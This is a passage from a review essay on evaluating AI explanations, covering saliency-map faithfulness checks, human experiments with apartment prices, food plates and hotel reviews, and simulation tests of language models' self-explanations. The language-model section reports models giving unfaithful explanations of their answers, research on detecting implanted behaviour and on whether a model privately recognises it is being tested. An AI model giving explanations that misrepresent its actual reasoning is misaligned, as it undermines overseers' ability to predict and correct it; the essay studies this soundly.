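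So correctness can matter a good deal when people have no other information, but the relationship was uneven. The effect of lowering correctness from 100 to 85% was too uncertain to interpret, and at 70% most of the benefit had already gone. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. These results are compatible with those of Nguyen and Colin if the methods compared in those studies differed too little in faithfulness to affect people, or if none was faithful enough to help. But Baer and colleagues also used forward simulation, and their simulated AI was never wrong, so participants had no errors to catch.

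### Reasons to test faithfulness anyway

Faithfulness tests can be useful even if their scores are only weakly linked to human performance. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses postcode needs an explanation that reflects the model, whether or not it helps loan officers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) defends faithfulness as a basis for detecting bias and finding faults. Implausible heatmaps would get low box scores, but Wang and Wang say they may be the most valuable kind, because they can expose a classifier that relies on something absurd.

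Tests with people can also miss problems that faithfulness tests can catch. In Nguyen's experiment, a map highlighting the most prominent object in the image did about as well as real explanations of the classifier. Nobody could have told from the participants' answers that the map did not explain the classifier at all.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. A heatmap that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this test. Mucsányi and colleagues single out Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would.

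This argument supports faithfulness as a minimum requirement, a more modest role than ranking methods by small differences in a deletion score. It also does not show that any particular score is reliable. Guided Backpropagation did best on the automatic scores in the comparison by Kares and colleagues, even though it had failed the randomisation check.

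## Apartment prices: predicting a model and using it well

The heatmap experiments tested people either on judging a classifier's labels or on predicting them, so they could not show whether the people who predict a model best also use it best. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had each participant both predict a model and use it for the same apartment. The final version, from 2021, reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 American online workers. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before each one.

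### One apartment, two guesses

Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model fitted to real sales. The simpler version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The longer version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Two groups worked with each version: one saw the coefficients (a "clear" model) and the other saw only the resulting price (a "black box"). A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, described below, the experimenters chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the four groups with a model differed only in how it was presented.

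The 1,250 participants in Experiment 1 practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then worked through twelve more without feedback. One of the twelve had two bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,240 square feet. A trial with this apartment might have gone like this:

1. The participant studies the apartment and guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million.
2. She sees the actual prediction, $1.3 million, and rates her confidence in it.
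3. With both figures still on the screen, she gives her own estimate of the sale price, $1.1 million.

Her *simulation error* is the difference between her guess at the model's prediction and the actual prediction, which is $100,000. Her *deviation* is the difference between the model's prediction and her own estimate of the price, which is $200,000. The apartment had sold for $999,000, so her prediction error, which is the decision outcome, was about $100,000, while the model's was about $300,000. Departing from the model helped her in this case. Over the ten ordinary apartments, however, participants were less accurate than the model, and on average they would have done better by following it more closely.

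The last two apartments tested *error correction*, so for them a large deviation is a good sign. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Apartment 11, the exception mentioned above, had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two versions priced it at $1.2 million and $1.1 million. Apartment 12, an invented one, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both versions priced it at $1.5 million.

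### Better prediction without better use

Combining the reported test statistics with the group sizes gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants vary. On the ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions better than the other three groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. Yet they followed the model no more closely than people with the black-box eight-feature version. The two groups' deviation from the model's predictions differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was far from significant, although the experimenters had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000.

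All four groups with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than the group without one. Of the four, the group with the clear eight-feature model did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after running the experiment, but it recurred in their second one.

Visible coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. On apartment 12, the clear groups stayed closer to the inflated price than the black-box groups did. The reported variances imply a gap of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. On apartment 11, deviation from the model's price did not differ significantly between the clear and black-box groups, but people with a clear model gave estimates further from the true sale price. On both apartments, every group with a model gave higher prices than the group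 without one.

A researcher who ran only the simulation test would have concluded that the clear two-feature model was best. Participants' self-reports would have supported the same conclusion, because they were more confident in its predictions than in those of the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though this difference did not recur in Experiment 2. Neither advantage carried over to the prices participants gave.

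### Why the harm came and went

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

In Experiment 3, about 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model. They then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This allowed the experimenters to calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance to the model's price that a person moves:

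weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who moves from $1 million to $1.15 million after seeing a prediction of $1.3 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature and black-box eight-feature groups again did not differ significantly, but they differ in both transparency and number of features, so opposite effects can cancel out. Across both versions of the model, transparency significantly affected the weight of advice (p = 0.001), and the signs of the reported contrasts suggest that people followed the clear models more. In Experiment 1, people with clear models had deviated slightly more. Whether visible coefficients affect reliance on a model may therefore depend on whether people have already committed to their own estimate.

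People with clear models also corrected mistakes better in Experiment 3 than in the earlier experiments, and about as well as people with black boxes. Perhaps the coefficients had previously distracted them from the odd layout, which they now noticed while pricing the apartment unaided. Experiment 4 tested this idea with 800 people, who used only the two-feature model and no longer had to guess its predictions. Half of them saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

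The table shows how much less people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the coefficients.

| Experiment | What participants did before giving their final price | Loss of correction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed the model's prediction, then saw it | 0.19 |
| 2 | The same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | Gave their own estimate, then saw the prediction | 0.01 (not significant) |
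| 4, no message | Saw the prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with message | Saw the prediction and the warning | 0.00 (not significant) |

Experiment 4 also included an invented apartment with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. For this apartment, the message reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations. The remaining loss was no longer significant, but it may not be zero.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload: people busy with the coefficients overlook what is strange about the apartment. There is fairly good evidence that people overlook it, since both an early estimate and a warning removed most of the harm. The evidence for overload as the cause is weaker, because the clear model in Experiment 4 displayed only two coefficients and a constant, and the number of features had no strong effect on error correction in the earlier experiments. Another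 possibility is that visible arithmetic makes an inflated price look justified, because someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each sees a reason for the total. A warning about the bathrooms would help in that case too, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

Guessing the model's prediction first could also have affected people's own estimates. In Experiments 1 and 2, their guess stayed on the screen while they chose a price. People with a black box tended to guess too low for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and the low figure may have pulled their own estimates down towards a sensible price. People with the clear two-feature model guessed more accurately, so they saw a higher figure. The harm remained when Experiment 4 dropped this step, so guessing first was not necessary for it, though it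 may have affected how large the harm was.

A pilot for Experiment 3 suggests that learning to predict a model can influence people's decisions even when its prediction isn't on the screen. For each apartment, people gave their own estimate, saw the model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model soon gave first estimates closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had absorbed the rule about bathrooms and square feet. The rule would help them with ordinary apartments, but it would also make them repeat the model's mistakes.

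The error-correction result rests on narrow evidence. The unusual apartments all exposed the same flaw in one linear model, and the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy. Those with a two-feature model could also see six facts that the model did not use, and may have thought it crude. The experiments lead to three modest suggestions: asking users for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases with a separate program, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

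### Which explanations help people predict a model

When a model is too complicated to show as a formula, developers use methods such as LIME to explain it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such methods help people predict a model's output, but did not measure decisions. The next section describes the food-plate experiment, which directly compared a proxy task with a decision.

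Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the students worked with four kinds of explanation:

- *Anchor* gives a rule that almost guarantees the output, such as the presence of the word "bittersweet" in a positive review.
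- *Decision boundary* changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- *Prototype* shows the most similar stored case and the features that matter for the similarity.
- *Composite* combines all of these with LIME.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's output for it, and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

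The design closes several loopholes in earlier simulation tests. Students never saw explanations for the cases they had to predict, so the explanations could not reveal the output directly. Half of the model's outputs in the forward test were wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the true answer. They also had to answer every question, so an explanation method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases.

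The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received explanations. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
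| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 figures are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, so the tests could have missed useful effects. Nobody repeated the tests without explanations, so some of any improvement could come from a second attempt at the same questions. Still, the best result agrees with the apartment experiments. For the income records, LIME gives a short list of weights for meaningful columns, much like a clear linear model.

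Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. These ratings did not predict whether the students then answered correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated in both domains but did not clearly help in either. A developer who cannot run a decision study should therefore not assume that a satisfaction survey can replace a simulation test.

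### When predicting the model is the real task

The apartment experiments show that performance on simulation tasks can be a poor guide to decision quality, but some people who need explanations don't make that kind of decision. An auditor checking whether a lending model uses postcode needs to know how the model would treat an applicant from a different one, not whether the applicant would have repaid. Engineers looking for inputs on which a model fails and field workers who must apply a decision rule from memory also need to know what the model would do. A counterfactual simulation test is a small version of the work these people do. If the participants are auditors or engineers, it comes close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation.

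Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could themselves see from the coefficients that the model would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The same coefficients helped the experimenters find the flaw but made participants less likely to correct its effects, a difference that a single "interpretability" score would hide.

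Simulation tests are also convenient to run. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, so researchers can use any input, including invented ones, and don't have to wait to find out, for example, who repaid a loan. Hase and Bansal also point out that people in a simulation test can face much more varied cases than automatic scores cover, since those scores fix in advance how a model should respond to a few standard changes.

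One objection to simulation tests is that an auditor with access to the model can change the postcode and run it. Her difficulty is usually thinking to check the postcode, and a test that gives her the altered application skips that step. The case for simulation tests is strongest where running the model is impractical or would not settle the question.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

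In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used simulation tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, but the explanations may be unfaithful. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the original answer was correct.

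Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, treat this kind of prediction as the test of faithfulness itself. They gave 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees and others to classify, along with moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

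normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions improve from 80 to 86% correct, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37%. However, between 5 and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it would take no active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Several of the datasets record what happened, such as whether a cancer recurred, but the score does not depend on these outcomes.

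An explanation can raise this kind of score without revealing much about the model itself. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had models answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, with another language model as the predictor. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for a justification written afterwards. But most of the benefit remained when they used one model's reasoning to predict a different model. The Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18 points on average. Much of the benefit evidently came from clarifying the passage. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that explanations borrowed from another model that had given the same answer did nearly as well as a model's own, which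 added only 2 to 4 points of normalised gain.

Another difficulty is that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests overlook this variation and are therefore unsuitable for self-explanations. It seems to be a limited problem in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, who calculated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for one model and 91% for another. The actual explanations reached about 35% for both.

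Most of this work uses language models as the predictors, and people may benefit much less from explanations. In an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The same kinds of explanation improved the accuracy of language-model judges by an average of 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the judge. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, a language-model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. A gain measured with a language model as the predictor is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help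 a human auditor.

Simulation has also become a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They rewarded a model when a second model could use its written reasoning to predict the answer it would give without the cue. The second model's score for detecting the influence of such cues rose by 35 points, compared with 2 points for more general changes to the questions. Planted cues are evidently much easier to train for, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how informative the reasoning is elsewhere.

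Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for more natural test cases. Their software searches real conversations for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Another language model then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve these predictions, though all three had helped to uncover deliberately implanted behaviour in earlier work.

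Karvonen and colleagues accept the objection that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt, and call their test "only a proxy for real use cases". They defend it by arguing that investigators most need such tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model has privately recognised that it is being tested. Those questions have no answer key, so the best available evidence is how well a tool does on questions of the same form that do have one. Failure on these is a bad sign for the harder cases, but success would be reassuring only to the extent that the causes an edited prompt can reveal resemble the ones investigators are looking for.

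## Food plates: the same explanations tested by proxy and by decision

In the apartment experiments, the same people guessed the model's prediction and then used it, so the first task could influence the second. A cleaner comparison gives the same explanations to separate groups who do different tasks, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did with photographs of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. People working with an AI had often made worse decisions than the AI alone, though many researchers had expected the pair to do better than either alone. Buçinca and colleagues suspected this was partly because researchers were choosing explanations by the wrong tests. Some researchers tested how well people could predict the model, and others asked people which explanation they trusted and liked.

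### The same 24 plates in both tasks

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. An AI answered this question and gave an explanation. The AI was simulated, so the experimenters could choose what it got right. It was right about 18 plates and wrong about six, with three mistakes in each set of 12 questions.

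Participants saw one type of explanation in each dozen, in an order that varied from person to person:

- *Similar plates* were four photographs of other dishes that the AI put in the same category. Buçinca and colleagues call this type inductive, because participants have to work out the general pattern from examples.
- *Recognised ingredients* were a list of the main ingredients the AI had detected. Buçinca and colleagues call this type deductive, because it starts from general facts about ingredients. Participants still had to judge for themselves which ingredients were fatty.

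Both types of explanation gave participants a chance to catch the AI's mistakes. In one case the AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, so the list showed the wrong ingredients. In another it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so the "similar" plates did not match the photograph. Participants could notice either mistake without knowing much about nutrition.

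In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. The screen showed them the true fat content of each plate so that the task would measure their understanding of the AI rather than their knowledge of food.

In the decision task, 102 people gave their own answers without seeing the true fat content. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation (the model-only condition), and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations. Participants in both experiments were American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They received a flat $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the decision task.

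### The ratings reversed

The table compares the two types of explanation in each task. An answer counts as correct in the proxy task if it matches the AI's answer, and in the decision task if it is true.

| | Proxy task: similar plates | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: similar plates | Decision task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
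| Share of participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers, all plates | 64% | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct answers where the AI was right | 72% | 72% | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers where the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output trusted it more when it showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Both differences are small on a five-point scale but statistically significant (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). Preferences shifted more sharply, with 62% of the first group preferring similar plates and 63% of the second preferring ingredients. That 25-point swing is well beyond what chance would produce in samples of this size. A developer who relied on preferences from the proxy task would have chosen the explanation that most decision-makers liked less.

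Accuracy did not reverse. In the proxy task, people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, whether it was right or wrong. In the decision task, the explanations also look equal if one considers all plates together, because the AI was right about three-quarters of them:

- similar plates: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74
- ingredients: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73

The averages don't show that, on the plates the AI got wrong, people were 15 percentage points more accurate with similar plates than with ingredients (p = 0.01). Each person saw three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation. On average, they answered 1.9 of the three correctly with similar plates and 1.4 with ingredients. On the plates the AI got right, accuracy was slightly higher with ingredients (81%) than with similar plates (78%), but the difference was not significant.

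Neither explanation helped people do better than the AI, whose recommendations were right 75% of the time. Per 100 plates, people shown similar plates overrode about 16 of the 25 wrong recommendations, but also 16 or 17 of the 75 right ones. People shown ingredients overrode 12 wrong ones and about 14 right ones.

Which explanation is better therefore depends on how often the AI errs and how serious its errors are. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 83% of the time, those shown ingredients would give more correct answers overall. They would still catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which could matter more in medicine than in a diet app.

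### When trust and preference mislead

In the decision task, participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanation helped them catch the AI's mistakes. Participants trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful. Yet they accepted 52% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 37% for the AI that showed similar plates. They said they understood the AI's recommendations equally well with both types of explanation.

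However, both ratings and performance were higher with explanations than without them. People who saw either type of explanation trusted the AI more than the model-only group did (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26), and gave more correct answers (74% against 68%). The abstract's statement that subjective measures did not predict performance is true only of the comparison between the two explanation types.

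The six-point gain over the model-only group is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. That group had only 19 members and, judging by the reported statistics, the analysis treated some 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Someone who knows little about food will tend to make many mistakes, so 24 answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from 24 people. The comparison between the two explanation types does not have this problem, because that analysis compared each person with themselves.

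Buçinca and colleagues also do not report the model-only group's accuracy when the AI was wrong, so it is unclear which explanation changed people's behaviour. If that group answered 78% correctly when the AI was right, it must have answered about 38% correctly when the AI was wrong, and both explanations reduced overreliance. If it answered 72% correctly when the AI was right, it answered 56% correctly when the AI was wrong, and the ingredient lists increased overreliance.

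Other experiments also suggest that ratings can mislead. In the apartment experiments, people were more confident in one model's predictions but did not follow them more closely. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias.

A 2021 follow-up by Buçinca and others tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than plain explanations did, but participants liked them less. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most beneficial design in the 2021 experiment received the worst ratings. If people dislike effort, they may systematically give low ratings to designs that help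 by making them think harder.

Ratings may also depend on the task people have just done. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, describes an experiment on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Participants rated their understanding of a model lower after they had to apply it. A proxy task requires people to apply their understanding, so ratings given after it may differ from ratings given after a decision, even when the explanations are identical.

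### Required and optional attention

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. People who are asked to predict the AI's decision have to study the AI and its explanation, while people who are asked about the food can look at the plate, accept or reject the recommendation, and skip the explanation. People generally avoid mental effort, even in serious work such as medical diagnosis, so an explanation may do well in a test that requires people to study it and badly when studying it is optional.

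In the proxy task, participants rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than the similar plates (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 61% said the lists required more thinking. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to do this thinking preferred the easier explanation. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided the thinking by relying on the AI. Participants may also have taken a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, which would explain why they trusted it more while catching fewer of its mistakes.

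If this account is right, a proxy task can miss an important practical advantage of an easy explanation, that people will bother to use it. When people have to read both the easy explanation and the hard one, they may predict equally well with either.

The decision data fit this account only in part. Participants accepted 81% of the AI's right recommendations and 52% of its wrong ones. If they had skipped the ingredient lists and simply deferred to the AI, they would have accepted both equally often. Knowledge of food alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the group without an AI answered only 46% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, no better than chance. Many people must have used the lists at least some of the time. The experimenters did not measure attention directly, for instance by tracking eye movements, and they asked about mental demand only in the proxy task.

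The best evidence for the account came from a small study meant to explain the ratings. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in a laboratory with both types of explanation while thinking aloud. The researchers expected the same preferences as in the online decision task. Instead, eight participants preferred similar plates, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand, much as in the proxy task.

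Buçinca and colleagues think that having to talk about the explanations made people pay attention to them. If so, the problem extends well beyond research on explanations, because thinking aloud is a standard way to test software. A designer who watched users talk through a decision might misjudge how they behave when working silently.

The study's participants saw the decision task's screens, which showed the AI's recommendation but not the true fat content. Their ratings still resembled those from the proxy task, so differences between the two tasks' screens cannot explain why their ratings differed from those in the online decision task.

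But the participants themselves might explain the result, since graduate students in their twenties may have different preferences from online workers. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If 37% of such students preferred similar plates, as in the online decision task, eight or more out of 11 would do so only about 2% of the time. Many participants said that similar plates made mistakes easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw similar plates. This is the reverse of the online result and complicates the account.

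Five later studies by Vasconcelos and others, summarised in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), give the idea about effort some independent support. Vasconcelos and others treat overreliance as a choice, in which people check an AI's answer when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when accuracy earned a larger reward. In the food-plate experiment, participants were paid the same whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to make the effort.

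### What the two tasks did not have in common

The experiments used the same plates, explanation types and AI accuracy, but they differed in more than the question they asked participants. Only people in the proxy task knew the true fat content, so they could judge the AI's reasoning against the facts when they rated their trust. Only people in the decision task saw the AI's answer, and the explanations they saw repeated it. For example, the similar plates came with a statement that they did or did not exceed the fat threshold. Proxy participants also rated their trust after every 12 plates, while decision participants did so after every four. Any of these differences might have contributed to the reversal.

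The displayed fat content also weakened the proxy task as a test of understanding. A participant could ignore the explanation, compare the true figure with the threshold and assume that the AI would answer correctly. This strategy would have predicted 75% of the AI's answers, more than the 64% that participants predicted correctly, but it would have failed on all of the AI's mistakes.

Participants used the explanations somewhat, but not very effectively. They predicted a false answer for 40% of the plates the AI got wrong and for 28% of those it got right, a difference of only 12 points. When the AI had not used appropriate examples or ingredients, participants still said that it had about half the time. Because they understood so little about the AI, the task was unlikely to show that one explanation conveyed more than the other.

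The evidence that the two tasks disagreed is thus weaker for accuracy than for ratings. When the AI was wrong, similar plates led to 15 points higher accuracy in the decision task and 1 point lower accuracy in the proxy task. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives this 16-point difference a margin of error of 13 to 16 points, so the disagreement is probably real, but the evidence is borderline.

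Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost identical designs and found the same main differences to be significant. They give no figures for the repetition. Repeating the experiments makes it unlikely that the results were due to chance, but it could not remove the differences between the tasks.

The experiment compared only two explanation types, so it shows that a proxy test can mislead, but not how often. It also used only one kind of proxy task. Rong and colleagues describe a study in which people changed a text to alter the model's output, and this task revealed differences between explanations that had not appeared in forward simulation. Some proxy tasks may therefore predict decision results better than the one used with the food plates.

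### How strongly later papers put the result

The wording already varies within the original paper. Its title says that proxy tasks "can be misleading" and its hypothesis says that their results "may not predict" those of realistic tasks, but the abstract says that they "did not predict" them. The cautious versions are accurate, and the stronger one is fair for trust and preference in this experiment. It is less fair for accuracy, because the proxy task showed no difference and so gave no indication of which explanation was better.

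In their survey's review of findings, Rong and colleagues say that people may prefer different explanations in a real application than in a simulated one, which is close to what the experiment showed. In their guidelines for designing user studies, they cite the same experiment for a stronger claim, that "even slight differences in the tasks may void the validity" of proxy findings. But the tasks in the experiment differed more than slightly, since participants had to answer a different question with different information on the screen.

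Rong and colleagues also list the experiment among those in which explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI. That classification depends on the comparison with the 19 people in the model-only group.

Shu and colleagues (2026) are more exact, citing only the finding that ratings of trust and preference did not predict performance on the same decisions. They use it to argue for training a language model's explanations on people's decisions instead of their preferences.

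### Independent experiments with examples and rules

No independent team appears to have repeated the pair of food-plate experiments. The closest parallel is an experiment on insulin doses in *Evaluating XAI*, by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021). They submitted their article a month before Buçinca and colleagues presented theirs, so neither team was following up the other's results. Healthy participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes, and a program advised them how much insulin to take. One group saw rules, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Another group saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. A third group saw no explanation.

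The researchers measured understanding of the program in one experiment and decisions in another. They expected rules to improve understanding, which would in turn improve decisions. Rules did improve understanding slightly, but neither type of explanation made decisions more accurate than advice alone. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

In this study, the test of understanding found a benefit that did not appear in decisions, whereas with the food plates, decisions showed a difference that the proxy task had missed. Results from one kind of test therefore need not carry over to the other. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that explanations of single cases, whether by rule or by example, did not help because they left out the underlying reasons.

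Other researchers have compared examples with rules using only decision tasks, and they have not consistently found an advantage for examples. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 659 people identified handwritten digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive. Each person saw the AI's answer with one of three types of explanation or none. People agreed with wrong answers most often when they saw examples, the opposite of the food-plate result.

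The way the examples were chosen may explain the difference. For the digits, software picked the examples most similar to the one on the screen from the class the AI had predicted. A sloppy 4 that the AI read as a 9 would therefore appear with 9s that looked like it, making the mistake seem reasonable. The churros came with plates of a visibly different food. Examples can thus expose an error or make it more convincing, depending on how closely they resemble the item being judged. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with photographs also had mixed results. Nearest examples helped people check labels for everyday objects but made them worse at checking dog breeds.

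How hard an explanation is to use may also matter. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 184 people with little or no trading experience decided whether to buy or sell stocks. When the AI was confident, those who saw rules made the right decision 50.5% of the time, compared with 43.0% for those who saw examples. The researchers argue that people ignored the examples because comparing several stock charts is hard. They expect examples to work better with pictures, which people can compare at a glance. This fits the idea that people use explanations when doing so is easy. But both scores are close to chance, so they give little reason to recommend either type.

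Casolin and colleagues tested both understanding and reliance in a two-part experiment with 274 people. They compared AI advice alone with advice accompanied by examples, feature-based explanations or both. None of the explanations made people rely on the AI more appropriately. Those that included examples seemed to make its predictions easier to interpret, yet people who saw them followed more of its wrong advice. Easier interpretation evidently did not lead people to check the AI, so effort alone cannot explain why they followed wrong advice.

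## Hotel and product reviews: how much an explanation could have helped

In the food-plate task, people who saw explanations scored six points higher than people who saw only the AI's recommendation. That is nearly all the possible improvement if nobody could have gained more than seven points, but only a small part of it if a careful person could have gained forty. Two experiments with written reviews show how much the possible gain can differ between tasks, and a later reanalysis of both offers a way to estimate it.

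### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their dataset has 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid workers. People do no better than chance at telling them apart. A linear model that adds up a weight for each word, trained on 80% of the reviews, classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. It does better than people partly because invented reviews tend to contain less concrete and sensory language.

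Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The heatmaps shaded the ten words with the largest weights, without showing whether a word counted toward "genuine" or "fake". The example-based explanations showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the training data.

| Shown with the review | Correct answers |
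|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Heatmaps without the AI's answer helped only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small benefit came from the three practice reviews. One of the fake ones had many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant reported looking for that pattern later.

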